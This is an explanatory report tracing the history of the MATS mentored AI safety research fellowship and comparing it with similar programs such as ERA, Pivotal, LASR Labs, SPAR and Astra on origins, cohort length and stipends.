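# How the MATS mentorship fellowship model spread through AI safety

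## What is the MATS model, and what would count as copying it?

AI safety researchers try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Much of their work concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Since 2021, many new researchers have entered the field through mentored research fellowships, which are fixed-length programs where newcomers each do a research project under an experienced researcher, usually with pay. MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, is the largest and best known of these programs. It reported 631 alumni when it invited applications for the winter of 2027 (MATS, 2026). Many other programs in the US, the UK and continental Europe now look much like it. Judging whether they copied MATS requires knowing what it does, when it began doing each part, and what evidence copying would leave.

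Most sciences train researchers through the doctorate. AI safety has doctoral students too, but several things pushed it towards shorter programs outside universities. One is that its supervisors often work for organizations that can't award degrees. The mentors on MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, for example, include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and of small nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center.

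The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), the group that started MATS, called alignment research "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers do not yet share a set of problems and methods. There would therefore be little agreed material for a standard syllabus. SERI (2022) instead proposed backing many research agendas at once and pairing each newcomer with a mentor who already had one, because it believed that one-to-one work with a mentor teaches alignment research faster and better than reading does. The organisers also thought that many capable people stayed out of the field because they knew nobody who could mentor them, had no peers to talk to, lacked savings, or disliked the risk. The fellowship responds to these obstacles by providing a mentor, a cohort (the group of fellows who start and finish together) and a stipend.

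Those reasons come from people who run such a program, so they deserve some caution. The break with universities is also only partial. MATS came out of a university, and MATS (2023) listed New York University researchers among the mentors for winter 2023–24. MATS likens its application process to "applying to PhD supervisors". The comparison is fair, because a fellow gets something like a compressed version of the first months of doctoral supervision, without the degree.

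### From a six-week trial to three cohorts a year

MATS began in late 2021 as a trial with a single mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The name then stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. The organisers asked discussion leaders on AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course with roots in Cambridge, to name promising participants. They interviewed these people and paid those they chose to take part for ten hours a week over six weeks. As SERI explained that December, participants worked through Hubinger's reading list, and then each wrote a "distillation", a clearer and longer account of an existing piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for the field). Hubinger would judge the ten to fifteen resulting posts and decide who went on to two months of original research on problems from a list Hubinger had drawn up.

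So the trial had no open call and no choice of mentor, and participants did no new research until they had passed it. But its purpose was the same as that of MATS today. SERI wanted to help people move from finishing a reading group to working on alignment for a living.

The summer 2022 program is the first that a present-day applicant would recognise. SERI named six mentors in its call for applications, each of whom had written their own selection questions, and applicants could try for several. The plan had three phases:

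- four weeks of part-time reading and discussion online, from 6 June to 1 July, at about ten hours a week;
- a two-week "research sprint" from 4 to 15 July, in which a fellow and a mentor tested whether they suited each other;
- eight weeks of intensive research in Berkeley, from 25 July to 16 September, during the US summer break.

After that, promising fellows could receive further funding if their mentors agreed. This was the origin of what MATS now calls the extension phase, in which selected fellows are funded for further months of research. SERI described the programme as "mentor-centered". Mentors could leave whenever they liked, and the organisers said they would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because mentor time was their scarcest resource. According to MATS's *Summer 2022* page, 31 fellows and seven mentors took part, and the online part lasted five weeks.

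MATS soon added support staff and a London extension. In the winter of 2022–23 the organisers set up a Scholar Support team ("scholar" was for years the MATS word for a fellow), whose staff coached fellows and helped them past obstacles, according to MATS's *Winter 2023* page. That role later grew into the research manager, who works alongside the research mentor and meets fellows regularly to help with planning, obstacles and careers. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid the AI company Conjecture to host the London extension for a cohort that had started in Berkeley. In September 2023 the leaders of MATS co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office where fellows could continue their projects. The Summer 2023 cohort's extension lasted four months, according to MATS's *Summer 2023* page.

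MATS became independent of Stanford in the same year. Its organisers were still advertising jobs at "SERI MATS" in June 2023, but *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme as "formerly SERI MATS". MATS incorporated as a US nonprofit around its summer 2024 cohort, when it also took on at least four mentors in AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should control AI.

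Most recently, in 2026, MATS held its first autumn cohort as part of what MATS (2026) described as a shift to three fellowships a year. It also added tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organisations. The initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. The name no longer includes the word "theory", and the subject matter now extends well beyond theory. As in 2022, each fellow still has a mentor and a project within a cohort of fixed length.

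| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Main research phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 8 weeks |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 2 months |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 8 weeks |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 10 weeks |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 10 weeks |
| Summer 2026 (as planned) | 120 | 100 | 12 weeks |

The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. In summer 2022 there were more than four fellows per mentor, while the plan on MATS's *Summer 2026* page works out to 1.2. The drop is partly due to how mentors are counted, because those in the larger teams share projects and a fellow may have two or three mentors. Even so, mentors seem less scarce for MATS than when SERI called their time the limiting constraint. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, 115 people applied to be mentors that summer and 57 served. By comparison, about 2,200 people applied for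 the 120 fellow places in summer 2026, according to *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, MATS's analysis of its own admissions.

### One cohort, from application to extension

The autumn 2026 cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December. Applicants had until 7 June to complete a general application, which took an hour or two, and choose one or more of seven tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance. Those who passed this stage then applied to individual streams within their tracks. A stream is the research line of one mentor or team, and its mentors could ask for interviews, coding tests or writing samples before MATS made its offers. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS has added more central testing before the mentors' review. The deadline was 6 September for a 19 January start, so successful applicants wait more than four months.

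Most fellows moved to Berkeley and some to London, usually to be near their mentor. MATS paid a stipend and covered housing, meals, travel and computing. It arranges US exchange visitor (J-1) visas for fellows from abroad who go to Berkeley, but offers no visa support for London. It allows remote participation case by case.

What happened next depended on the stream. In the one run by Anthropic's researchers, mentors first pitched projects they wanted to see done. Fellows had about a week to try some of them out before submitting their preferences. From the second week, each fellow had a project, and whoever had pitched it became the primary mentor. Other streams were simpler. The mentors of one on cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. A biosecurity mentor offered "wide latitude" to choose a topic, subject to agreement, and two half-hour meetings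 a week, but warned fellows not to expect help with debugging code.

From then on, fellows met their mentors for at least an hour each week and exchanged messages in between. Most also met with a research manager, who tracked the project and tried to unblock it when it stalled. MATS also arranges seminars and workshops. In its description of the program for prospective applicants, MATS (2026) adds weekly lightning talks and plenty of socializing, and discourages anyone who wants a structured curriculum or an academic credential from applying.

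The research phase has two milestones. Fellows submit a research plan about halfway through, and at the end they present their work at a symposium to members of the wider AI safety community. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS said it would award extension places based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones, in which reviewers and fellows do not know each other's names.

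The extension lasts six to twelve months and usually begins about two weeks after the main program. Roughly 80% of those who apply are accepted. Three quarters of all fellows continue into the extension, and MATS estimates that it accounts for about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the program. For most fellows, the advertised ten or twelve weeks are the shorter part of the fellowship, so another organisation could match those weeks exactly and still offer a much smaller program.

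### Ten weeks or twelve

The main phase of MATS now normally lasts twelve weeks, but its length has varied. It was eight weeks up to the summer of 2023, preceded by several weeks of part-time online training. It was ten weeks in the summers of 2024 and 2025, and twelve in summer 2026. The autumn 2026 cohort was an exception, at ten weeks. The winter 2027 cohort returns to twelve, and MATS has scheduled the summer 2027 cohort for 1 June to 20 August, just under twelve weeks.

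MATS announced the ten-week autumn cohort and the move to three cohorts a year in the same post, but did not say that one led to the other. The dates tentatively suggest a connection. The third cohort had to fit between a summer program that ended in August and a winter one that starts on 19 January. A twelve-week cohort starting on 28 September would have fit, ending on 18 December, but it would have left staff about four and a half weeks, including Christmas, before the next intake. Ten weeks left them six and a half. University holidays cannot explain the ten-week length, because the cohort ran through the teaching term.

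### The template

For comparing other programs with MATS, four features are enough. Together they make up what the following sections call the template.

- Length: a research phase of about eight to twelve weeks, normally full-time, with fixed dates for the whole cohort, and a longer extension phase for selected fellows.
- Matching: applicants apply to a particular mentor or stream, and the mentor has a large say in who gets in.
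- Support: the program pays fellows and gives them a place to work among other fellows, often with housing, travel and computing as well, and a research manager supplements the mentor.
- Output: each fellow takes a research project from a written plan to a presentation before other researchers. There is no exam and no degree.

Here, a program counts as having copied MATS if its organisers took one or more of these features from MATS and would otherwise have built something different. Resemblance alone doesn't show this. Organisers may also copy one feature and come up with the other three themselves, so it makes sense to consider each feature separately.

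A feature shared with MATS is better evidence of contact when it is not an obvious choice. Any organiser who wants to recruit students will think of the summer, and any who wants people without savings will think of a stipend. A staff role between mentor and fellow, or a research plan due at the midpoint, is less obvious. Dates can also rule out copying of a particular feature. A program that was already running ten-week cohorts in 2022 did not get that length from MATS, whose research phase then lasted eight weeks, and influence may well have run in the other direction.

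### Four explanations and the traces they would leave

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They described three routes to this similarity, which they called "isomorphism". In all three, organisations influence one another or respond to shared pressures, but a fourth explanation requires neither.

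Funder influence, their "coercive" route, produces resemblance through what funders require, prefer or select. A funder that only backs ten-week fellowships will make them more common, even if it never asks a program to change. The clearest evidence would be a grant condition or call for proposals that fixes the length, selection method or expected output. The next clearest would be an organiser's statement that a redesign followed a funder's comments, or a record of differently shaped programs that applied for funding and failed to get it. A shared funder on its own is weak evidence. Open Philanthropy's grant for the London extension, for example, was for office space and operations, which shows that a funder paid for part of the template but not who originally wanted the extension.

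Under peer imitation, the "mimetic" route, organisers who are unsure what works copy someone who seems to have succeeded. MATS made this easy. In its first announcement, SERI offered to publish the story of how MATS came about for "other prospective community builders", and Rocket and colleagues later publicly explained the parts of the program and some of the thinking behind them. Someone could build a close copy without speaking to anyone in Berkeley. Evidence of imitation would include a launch post or funding application that names MATS, or wording and small design choices that reappear elsewhere. The lack of any mention of MATS is weaker evidence against copying, since organisers have no particular reason to list what they borrowed.

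The third route, which DiMaggio and Powell called "normative", runs through people. Those with shared training and contacts carry the same ideas about how to work from one organisation to the next, and may not think of it as copying. Evidence of this route would include staff moves, alumni who start their own programs, and advisers or mentors who serve several programs at once. Such ties are not hard to find. MATS lists its co-founder and chief executive, Ryan Kidd, as an adviser to Pivotal Research, which runs its own research fellowship, and to several other field-building organisations, which work to enlarge or strengthen a research field. A tie like this means the template could have spread from one organisation to the other. To show that it did, one would want to see a feature appear at the second organisation after the person became involved there.

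The fourth explanation is that organisers face the same practical constraints and so arrive at the same design without copying. If so, we should find programs that had the feature before MATS did, or whose founders explain it by university holidays, visas or the shortage of mentors. The history of MATS lends this some support. SERI put the 2022 research phase in the US summer break and justified its strict selection by the scarcity of mentor time. Visa rules still shape the program, since fellows who need a J-1 visa cannot take part in Berkeley part-time. Such constraints can account for a full-time summer program, and perhaps for a demanding application, but they do much less to explain a research manager or a closing symposium. If programs under quite different constraints share those features, some form of contact is the more likely explanation.

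## Which programs came before MATS, and which came after it?

The MATS trial began around late October 2021. When the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative announced it in early December, the organisers wrote that they had been running it for six weeks. A program that was already taking fellows in the summer of 2021 can't have started as a copy of MATS, but it could have borrowed from MATS later. So it helps to know both when a program first ran and when it acquired the features it now shares with MATS.

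### Earlier programs in Europe and at Stanford

AI Safety Camp is probably the oldest of these programs that still runs. It brings together people who want to test whether AI safety research suits them, and its organisers had held more than one camp by April 2019, two and a half years before the MATS trial. Oliver Habryka assessed it several times for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with risks to humanity's long-term future, and reprinted the earlier assessments in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report. In 2019 Habryka liked the idea of Europeans spending a week on alignment with other technically minded people. In the next round Habryka was more uncertain about this grant than any other, mainly because little evidence had come in on how the last two camps had gone. Habryka's biggest concern about the camps was that they might not offer enough feedback and mentorship.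 Everyone at the second camp had produced a write-up or some code, but it seemed that no alignment researcher had commented on the work.

The camp had cohorts, research projects and finished output before MATS did, but it may have been weak on the part that SERI later treated as central. It has also kept its own format, in which people apply to join teams.

Two other forerunners were at the University of Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre, ran a Summer Research Fellowship that Ozzie Gooen, another reviewer for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought was good but too small. FHI did not run it in 2021. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also began at Oxford, and was becoming an independent nonprofit in 2021. In a report on grants made through July of that year, the fund's reviewer guessed that GovAI had had most of its impact by training researchers and practitioners.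 GovAI was therefore training people before MATS began, though its current seasonal fellowships may have started later. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory of ways into the field, lists the next of these fellowships for summer 2027, in London and Washington.

The most important forerunner of MATS was SERI's own summer research internship, which it ran for Stanford students in 2020. In 2021 SERI opened the internship to applicants worldwide as a ten-week virtual program with mentors. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (2021) explained that junior researchers had few such openings that summer, most notably because FHI's fellowship wasn't available. FHI staff helped run the Stanford program instead.

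When SERI started MATS, it had already spent two summers running an internship that gave participants ten weeks, a mentor and a research project. MATS differed mainly in where the projects came from. SERI had advised internship applicants on the kinds of project they might propose, whereas in the MATS trial the problems came from Evan Hubinger's list, and from 2022 applicants answered questions that each mentor had set. MATS was also narrower, covering only alignment theory rather than all the main threats to human survival.

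SERI kept its older fellowship alongside MATS and ran both in Berkeley in the summer of 2022. *Launching the SERI Summer Research Fellowship* (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, 2022) offered ten weeks of paid, in-person research between June and August on AI, biosecurity, nuclear risk, climate change or field-building. The fellowship took 33 participants, two more than MATS that summer, but 21 of them worked remotely. SERI had offered applicants from abroad only remote places because it couldn't help with visas. The general fellowship stayed at Stanford when MATS left the following year, and in summer 2026 it was still offering Stanford students ten weeks of full-time research with a mentor (Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, 2026).

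### Cambridge and Switzerland in the summer of 2021

Nandini Shiralkar, an engineering student at Trinity College, founded the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) in April 2021, when SERI was taking its first applications from outside Stanford. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. By July, about three months before the MATS trial, Shiralkar was welcoming ten students from seven countries to the first CERI Summer Research Fellowship, which offered mentorship and training for research on pandemics, climate change, nuclear security and AI (Trinity College Cambridge, 2022).

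The Swiss program came before MATS. Naomi Nederlof worked for EA Geneva, a local group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Nederlof planned a six-week summer research program for up to ten students from Switzerland, which became the first program of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI). The Long-Term Future Fund's report dates it to the summer of 2021 but doesn't give a month. Even if the program had started on the last day of August, it would have ended by the middle of October, before the MATS trial began. CHERI later counted its 2024 cohort as its fourth, which is consistent with a first cohort in 2021.

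The organisers of these programs were in touch from the start. CHERI took four more students than it had planned, and according to the Long-Term Future Fund, other summer research programs had referred them after running out of places. CHERI had told the four that they could come but that it might not be able to pay them. The reviewer who approved their stipends cited the cancelled FHI program as a reason to think that summer places were scarce.

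Gooen assessed CHERI in May 2021, five months before MATS and before CHERI's first cohort had met. The assessment compared CHERI with its obvious models, the programs run by SERI at Stanford and FHI at Oxford. Gooen was unsure how many promising students at Swiss universities would not already be going to a competitive program elsewhere. But if the format worked, Gooen wrote, replicating it in other places with strong effective altruism groups "could be terrific".

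CERI and CHERI probably took something from SERI. Their names differ from SERI's by a letter or two, their subject matter was the same, and SERI had been running its program for a year when they started. This doesn't prove that Shiralkar or Nederlof worked from SERI's design. If they did copy one of these programs, SERI's and FHI's are the only plausible candidates, because MATS didn't exist yet.

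By the next summer the three initiatives were close enough to ask their fellows the same survey questions. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) had 24 fellows and CHERI had 21. CERI's *Introduction to the CERI Summer Research Fellowship* (2022) describes ten weeks of paid, in-person research from July to September, and the organisers expected about ten of the fellows to work on AI safety. CHERI's program lasted eight weeks. In 2022 MATS was only in its second round and was one of four mentored summer programs of roughly the same size.

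A fifth program, PIBBSS, was raising money while the MATS trial was under way. It is a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) grant report describes the plan as a summer research fellowship of ten to twelve weeks and lists EA Switzerland, the parent organisation of CHERI, as a recipient of the grant. Evan Hubinger, then the only mentor at MATS, reviewed the proposal for the fund. He therefore knew both plans well, but he was assessing a proposal that others had already written rather than designing it.

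The short-lived AI Safety Field Building Hub aimed to give mentors and money to people who wanted to organise things instead of doing research. Its founder grouped these programs together, listing the existing routes into research as "SERI MATS, MLAB, AI Safety Camp, SERI / CERI / CHERI summer programs, etc". (MLAB was a machine learning bootcamp.) Nothing in the list suggests that the other programs derived from MATS, although MATS comes first.

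### Are ERA and Pivotal siblings of MATS, or copies?

Both European initiatives later relaunched under new names. CERI's fellowship became the ERA Fellowship at the end of 2022, and CHERI became Pivotal Research in 2024. The organisers could have rebuilt their programs on the MATS model at that point, and MATS was by then large enough to be worth imitating.

Shiralkar gave other reasons for the first change. According to the Existential Risk Alliance's *Announcing ERA*, the name changed mostly because people kept confusing CERI with CHERI, SERI, BERI and LERI. A separate nonprofit would run the fellowship, and CERI would go back to being a student group. One commenter thought it was a mistake to drop "Cambridge" and its prestige. Shiralkar replied that the new name left room to run a similar program in another city. The announcement doesn't mention MATS and proposes reproducing only ERA's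 own program.

The program that followed in summer 2023 looks a good deal like MATS. ERA (2023) described eight weeks of research under an experienced mentor, with a research manager who met each fellow weekly to help with the project and career plans. Fellows wrote an abstract in the first week, gave presentations in the fifth, and held a research symposium in the eighth. The research manager and closing symposium suggest contact with MATS because they are less obvious features for a program to have.

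ERA's research managers seem to have grown out of CERI's subject leads, which makes the role weaker evidence of MATS's influence than it first appears. By summer 2022, CERI had given each subject area a lead, who assessed applications and found mentors for the fellows. Shiralkar was recruiting "focus area leads" for ERA in December 2022, and by the following summer a research manager headed each subject area. MATS had set up its Scholar Support team only the winter before. ERA's research managers also helped to choose the fellows and shaped the application process for their subjects, which mentors largely do at MATS. ERA may have picked up the weekly meetings from MATS, or both programs may have found that fellows with busy mentors need somebody else to talk to.

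It's harder to tell where the symposium came from. MATS and ERA both require something at the midpoint and end with presentations, and one may have taken this from the other. An organiser who had been to a university summer school might also do this without thinking about it.

ERA has stayed furthest from MATS in how it admits applicants. Applicants in 2023 outlined their own research project. Those accepted then worked with a research manager to refine the idea and find a suitable mentor, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023). At MATS the mentor comes first, and the project usually follows from the mentor's interests. If ERA had set out to copy MATS, it would most likely have adopted this mentor-first approach, since SERI had called its own program "mentor-centered". Moritz von Knebel, one of ERA's research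 managers, told Trinity that ERA itself had provided "a blueprint" for training researchers.

ERA's subject matter has moved closer to that of MATS. Its 2023 cohort of 31 fellows still included people working on climate tipping points and nuclear strategy. When ERA (2025) invited applications for its summer program, the program covered only catastrophic risks from AI. Many other organisations were turning to AI in those years, so MATS may not have influenced the change. The cohorts have stayed small. IIIT-H's *Cambridge ERA-AI Winter Fellowship to Nanda Rajiv*, a profile of one fellow by an Indian technology institute, reports that the winter 2026 cohort had thirty fellows, chosen from 3,000 candidates. The next cohort runs for ten weeks from 18 January 2027, one day before the winter MATS cohort starts.

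Pivotal resembles ERA more than it does MATS. Its 2024 applicants submitted a preliminary research proposal, and research managers then helped them improve it and identify mentors, in the same order as at ERA. Tilman Räuker may have brought this process with him, since he was ERA's research manager for technical AI safety before he became co-director of Pivotal alongside Tobias Häberli, CHERI's former program director. But CHERI was already asking for project ideas and matching fellows with mentors itself in 2022, so Räuker's arrival can't explain all of the similarity.

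ERA and Pivotal are better described as siblings of MATS. The three programs appeared within about four months of each other, and MATS grew directly out of SERI, which was probably also an example to the other two. But their scope differed, because MATS started as a specialised program on alignment theory while ERA and Pivotal covered every existential risk. ERA and Pivotal may have copied MATS only in particular features they added after 2022, and at least one of these, the research manager, has a good explanation other than copying MATS.

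### Pivotal's move to London

CHERI held its 2023 fellowship in Geneva. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (2023) promoted the location to applicants, saying it was especially keen on governance research because of its close connections with policy organisations. By 2024 the fellowship had moved to London, where Pivotal Research (2024) offered a nine-week program from 1 July to 30 August on technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity.

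The new venue was the office of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which the leaders of MATS had co-founded the previous September. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues announced that office, naming Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith of MATS among its team and the MATS extension phase among its first occupants. In its own announcement, Pivotal mentioned MATS only as a neighbour in the building, but Pivotal's fellows, whose program had previously run in another country, would now share an office with MATS fellows.

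In a comment, a reader called Oscar asked about the drawbacks of moving the fellowship to London. Oscar wrote that London had more projects of this kind, which would help with networking and finding mentors, but that the fellowship would be less distinct from ERA and MATS there and would be leaving mainland Europe, where such programs were scarcer. The objection is fair, because if London already had similar fellowships, another might do little more than compete with them for applicants and mentors, while people who could not move to Britain lost an option.

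Pivotal Research largely agreed with this. It replied that only the fellowship had moved, not the whole organisation, and that the main reason was the small size of the Swiss research community. Pivotal wanted fellows to spend the summer among other people working on the same problems. It had also learned from running fellowships away from the established centres that they weren't a good way to build a new centre, because they are seasonal and most people leave afterwards. Access to mentors was not a reason for the move, since Pivotal expected fellows and mentors to meet mostly online wherever the office was.

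The reply doesn't really answer the worry about distinctness. Pivotal accepted that drawback in exchange for a better environment for its fellows, and said it was considering other projects outside the main centres. Gooen had noticed the same weakness in 2021, before CHERI ran anything. People the Geneva group introduced to the field tended to leave, largely because the organisations they wanted to work for were elsewhere.

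Pivotal and MATS became more alike, though neither organiser said they wanted to imitate the other. LISA's founders argued that London was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and that many capable people could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. An organiser persuaded by those arguments would choose London whether or not MATS was there. But LISA's office existed partly because MATS's leaders had helped to set it up, so MATS made it easier for Pivotal to move next door, even if Pivotal's reasons for moving had nothing to do with MATS.

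### Programs that started later

Dates alone can't rule out copying by programs that began in 2023 or later, because MATS was well known by then and anyone designing a new program would probably have heard of it.

LASR (London AI Safety Research) Labs comes from AI Safety Hub. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs* says the early program was meant to match students with mentors for AI safety research. In summer 2023, participants worked in groups of three to five under a more senior researcher for twelve weeks, part-time or full-time, and aimed to write a paper suitable for a machine learning workshop. AI Safety Hub could not afford to pay them (AI Safety Hub, 2023). The organisers originally wanted to get people started in the field, and were pleasantly surprised by how good the research was.

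The program took the name LASR Labs for its summer 2024 cohort and moved into the LISA office. It still lasted twelve weeks and had participants work in teams, now of four people working full-time. LASR Labs named its predecessor when introducing itself to applicants. Its purpose has since shifted. For winter 2027, it was looking for people who wanted to join a technical AI safety team within a year, and it presented a published result as the way to get hired. The program now lasts thirteen weeks and pays a stipend, and another cohort is planned for June to September 2027.

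LASR's twelve-week length certainly did not come from MATS, since AI Safety Hub was running twelve-week projects in 2023, three years before MATS reached that length. LASR's use of teams is not a MATS feature either, since MATS matches individual fellows with mentors, although some fellows choose to work together.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023. It is part-time and remote, so people can combine it with a degree or a job. Its call for spring 2026 offered more than 130 projects running from 16 February to 16 May, most of them requiring between five and twenty hours a week. SPAR described this as the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship so far, but the comparison is by number of projects, and a SPAR project takes far fewer hours than a MATS one. Mentors review the applications for their own projects,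 which is closer to how MATS selects people than anything ERA or Pivotal does.

SPAR's stated aims also include giving mentors extra help with their research and practice in managing people. Several of its spring 2026 mentors came from MATS or from organisations whose staff also mentor at MATS, such as Google DeepMind. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs another part-time program that pairs newcomers with mentors, called MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Research Students).

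Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, took the first fellows into its Astra Fellowship in 2024, and former MATS staff later refounded the program. Larkin describes the current version as a fully funded, five-month, in-person program for people who want to move into full-time AI safety work or start an organisation, with no previous experience in the field required. The program is about twice as long as the main phase of MATS, but shorter than a MATS fellowship with an extension.

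AI companies now run programs too. Anthropic took the first cohort of its Fellows Program in 2025. Its researchers also mentor at MATS, so the company already knew the format. Larkin cites an acceptance rate near 1.6% on more than 2,000 applications, or a little over thirty places. In November 2026 Larkin added the Anthropic Residency, a paid research placement lasting six weeks to six months. It is for established technical leaders, so it shares little with MATS beyond a fixed term and some pay.

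Each of the later programs differs from MATS in at least one obvious way. LASR has teams, SPAR is part-time and remote, and Astra lasts five months. ERA and Pivotal, which run full-time summer cohorts of individual fellows, resemble MATS more closely, but they are the two that started before it. Judging influence by resemblance alone would therefore give the wrong history.

### How each program is linked to MATS

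No organiser seems to have said publicly that they modelled a new program on MATS. ERA and Pivotal both explained their relaunches at some length without naming MATS as a model, and LASR traced its origins to AI Safety Hub. This is only weak evidence against copying, which would be more likely to show up in funding applications or conversations between organisers.

The table below grades each link between programs as acknowledged, shared people, or resemblance only. "Shared people" means that somebody has worked for, advised or mentored at both programs, or that one organisation set up the other. This doesn't show that one program copied the other. For example, SPAR's mentors from MATS in 2026 can't explain how its founders designed it in 2023.

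| Program | First cohort | Recent size or round | Link to MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Before April 2019 | Recruiting for teams, November 2026 | Resemblance only |
| SERI summer fellowship | 2020 | Ten-week projects, summer 2026 | Shared people: SERI founded MATS |
| CERI, now ERA | July 2021 | About 30 fellows, winter 2026 | Resemblance only |
| CHERI, now Pivotal | Summer 2021 | Nine weeks in London, summer 2024 | Shared people: Ryan Kidd of MATS advises Pivotal |
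| **MATS** | **Trial from late October 2021** | **120 fellows planned, summer 2026** | |
| PIBBSS | Planned for summer 2022 | 10–12 weeks, as first planned | Shared people, weakly: Evan Hubinger assessed its grant |
| AI Safety Hub Labs, now LASR Labs | By summer 2023 | Next cohort June to September 2027 | Resemblance only, though it uses the office that MATS's leaders co-founded |
| SPAR | 2023 | More than 130 projects, spring 2026 | Shared people: some mentors come from MATS |
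| Astra Fellowship | 2024 | Five-month cohort from January 2026 | Shared people: former MATS staff refounded it |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 2025 | A little over 30 places, inferred from its acceptance rate | Shared people: Anthropic staff mentor at MATS |

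## Why do cohorts last about ten weeks, and what do fellows receive?

Ten weeks is a fair average for these programs, but few last exactly that long. Among the full-time programs most like MATS, Pivotal ran its summer 2026 cohort for nine weeks. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a ten-week cohort for winter 2027, when the MATS cohort lasts twelve weeks and the LASR Labs cohort thirteen. Anthropic's fellowship and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* are much longer, at four and five months.

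SPAR and AI Safety Camp run for about three months, but participants work from home and for far fewer hours than MATS fellows. Projects at the 2026 AI Safety Camp ran from 12 January to 19 April, and participants worked ten hours a week, according to the Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*. That comes to about 140 hours. A SPAR project takes between 65 and 260 hours, while a MATS fellow works 480 before any extension. A 260-hour SPAR project therefore equals only six and a half weeks of work at MATS.

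| Program | Recent or next cohort | Length | Approximate hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | 29 June to 28 August 2026 | 9 weeks | 360 |
| ERA | 18 January to 26 March 2027 | 10 weeks | 400 |
| MATS | 19 January to 10 April 2027 | 12 weeks | 480 |
| LASR Labs | 11 January to 9 April 2027 | 13 weeks | 520 |
| Anthropic Fellows | From January 2027 | 4 months | 690 |
| Astra | September 2026 to February 2027 | 5 months | 870 |
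| SPAR | 16 February to 16 May 2026 | 3 months, part-time | 65–260 |
| AI Safety Camp | 12 January to 19 April 2026 | 14 weeks, part-time | 140 |

(The hours for full-time programs assume a 40-hour week.)

Most of the programs that last nine to thirteen weeks used to be shorter. MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal have each added between one and four weeks since their early cohorts. ERA went from ten weeks to eight in 2023. It was still at eight in early 2026, according to the listing *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, but returned to ten that summer, according to Opportunities Corners' *Fully Funded ERA Summer Fellowship 2026 in Cambridge, UK*. If these organisers were copying MATS's length, one would expect them to have followed it to twelve weeks, but ERA and Pivotal haven't.

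### What a week pays

Programs quote their pay by the week, by the month or for the whole term, so the figures here are converted to weekly rates. LASR Labs pays £15,000 for thirteen weeks, or about £1,150 a week. ERA pays £10,000 for ten weeks, which is £1,000 a week. Pivotal pays £6,000 to fellows and £8,000 to senior fellows for nine weeks, or about £670 and £890 a week. A LASR participant therefore gets about 70% more a week than an ordinary Pivotal fellow in the same London office.

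Pivotal gives fellows who don't already live in London £2,000 towards housing, which narrows the gap. This adds about £220 a week and brings an ordinary fellow's weekly total to roughly £890, while LASR participants have to pay rent out of their stipends. All three programs also provide meals on working days and help with travel.

For winter 2026, ERA offered fellows free accommodation and a salary equivalent to £34,125 a year, or about £660 a week, according to Mansoura University's *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*. The weekly rate has since risen by about £340, but fellows now have to find and pay for their own rooms. ERA says it took housing costs into account when setting the stipend, so much of the increase probably makes up for the loss of free housing.

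According to its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS still provides housing, along with travel and weekday lunch and dinner, and its winter 2027 stipend is $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the full twelve weeks. LASR's stipend is worth about $1,500 a week at an illustrative exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. A MATS fellow therefore gets slightly more cash and pays no rent.

Sources give other figures for the MATS stipend. In its call for winter 2027 applications, MATS offered $6,400 a month, which matches $1,600 a week if a month means four weeks. Larkin was still listing $1,250 a week in November 2026, but that was the rate for the two previous cohorts. MATS offered $15,000 for twelve weeks in summer 2026 and $5,000 a month that autumn. In an older version of its FAQ, MATS told applicants that it could not fund them itself and that another organisation, AI Safety Support, would pay them $14,400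 for twelve weeks, or $1,200 a week.

| Program and cohort | Stipend | Per week | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | £6,000 or £8,000 | £670 or £890 | £2,000 towards it, outside London residents only |
| ERA, winter 2027 | £10,000 | £1,000 | From stipend |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | £15,000 | £1,150 | From stipend |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $19,200 | $1,600 | Provided |
| Astra, September 2026 | $8,400 a month | $1,940 | None listed |
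| Anthropic Fellows, May and July 2026 | $3,850 a week | $3,850 | None listed |

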